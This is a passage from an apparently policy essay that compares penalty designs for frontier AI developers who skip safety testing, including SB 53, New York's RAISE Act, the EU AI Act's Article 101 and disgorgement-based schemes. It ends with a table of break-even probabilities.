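SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. Even if the state were certain to win, it would have to prove a hundred violations to take the whole $100 million gain in the running example, and two to take the $2 million saved on the test. New York's RAISE Act, a similar transparency law, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, in the version that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025.

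Fines of this size may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but they are far too small to make it delay a release. The larger financial threat would still be a private lawsuit in which the plaintiff used the company's breach of its own framework as evidence.

### The European Union's turnover limit

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

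The EU AI Act's general rules on fines, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, list "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided" among the factors that can raise or lower a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made, such as those in a code of practice, but it does not mention the wrongdoer's gain. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the rules for general-purpose models differ from those for AI systems.

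Article 101 does not require the Commission to calculate what a frontier developer gained from an infringement. The Commission could probably still do so, since the article requires fines to be "dissuasive", and a fine smaller than the profit from the infringement would hardly deter a company. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The developer in the running example takes in $500 million every four weeks, or about $6.5 billion a year, so its maximum fine is about $195 million. That is nearly twice its gain, but the developer would run the tests only if it expected at least about a 50 percent chance of the maximum fine. The limit looks more effective for the largest companies. If OpenAI's turnover were the nearly $70 billion a year that Axios reported from unnamed sources, 3 percent would be about $2.1 billion. A 13 percent chance of that fine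 would be enough to offset a four-week head start worth $270 million, the rough guess made earlier for GPT-6.1 Astra. But the article uses the previous year's turnover, which for a company growing this fast may be less than half the current rate.

### The designs compared

The table applies each design to the running example. It assumes a fixed margin of $20 million, a harm-based award in one case out of five under Huang's substitution, a multiplier of 5 for the risk grade, a model that cost $1 billion to train and a turnover of $6.5 billion. Every total includes the $50 million in compensation, and the fines are the maximum for a first violation. The fourth column gives the chance of having to pay at which the developer would break even by skipping its tests.

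| Design | What someone has to measure | Total payment | Chance of paying needed to break even | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain plus a fixed margin | Gain, q and the court's likely error | $1.2 billion | 8.3% | The error is larger than the margin |
| Huang's substitution | Gain and q, with N in some cases | $2.8 billion on average | 3.6% | Developers expect disgorgement every time |
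| One-tenth harm, nine-tenths gain | Gain, q and a rough N | $1.9 billion | 5.2% | Every case needs an estimate of N |
| Greater of gain and harm | Gain, q and N | $10.05 billion | 1% | The award is nearly always the harm-based one |
| US criminal fine of twice the gain or loss | Gain and actual loss | $250 million | 40% | The fine ignores q and requires a crime |
| Gain multiplied by a risk grade | Gain, q and the grade | $5 billion | 2% | The gain is small or zero |
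| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Cost of computing | $150 million | 67% | The gain is large compared with the training cost |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Previous year's turnover | $245 million | 41% | The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum often enough |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Number of violations | $51 million | Not possible | The cap is far below the gain |
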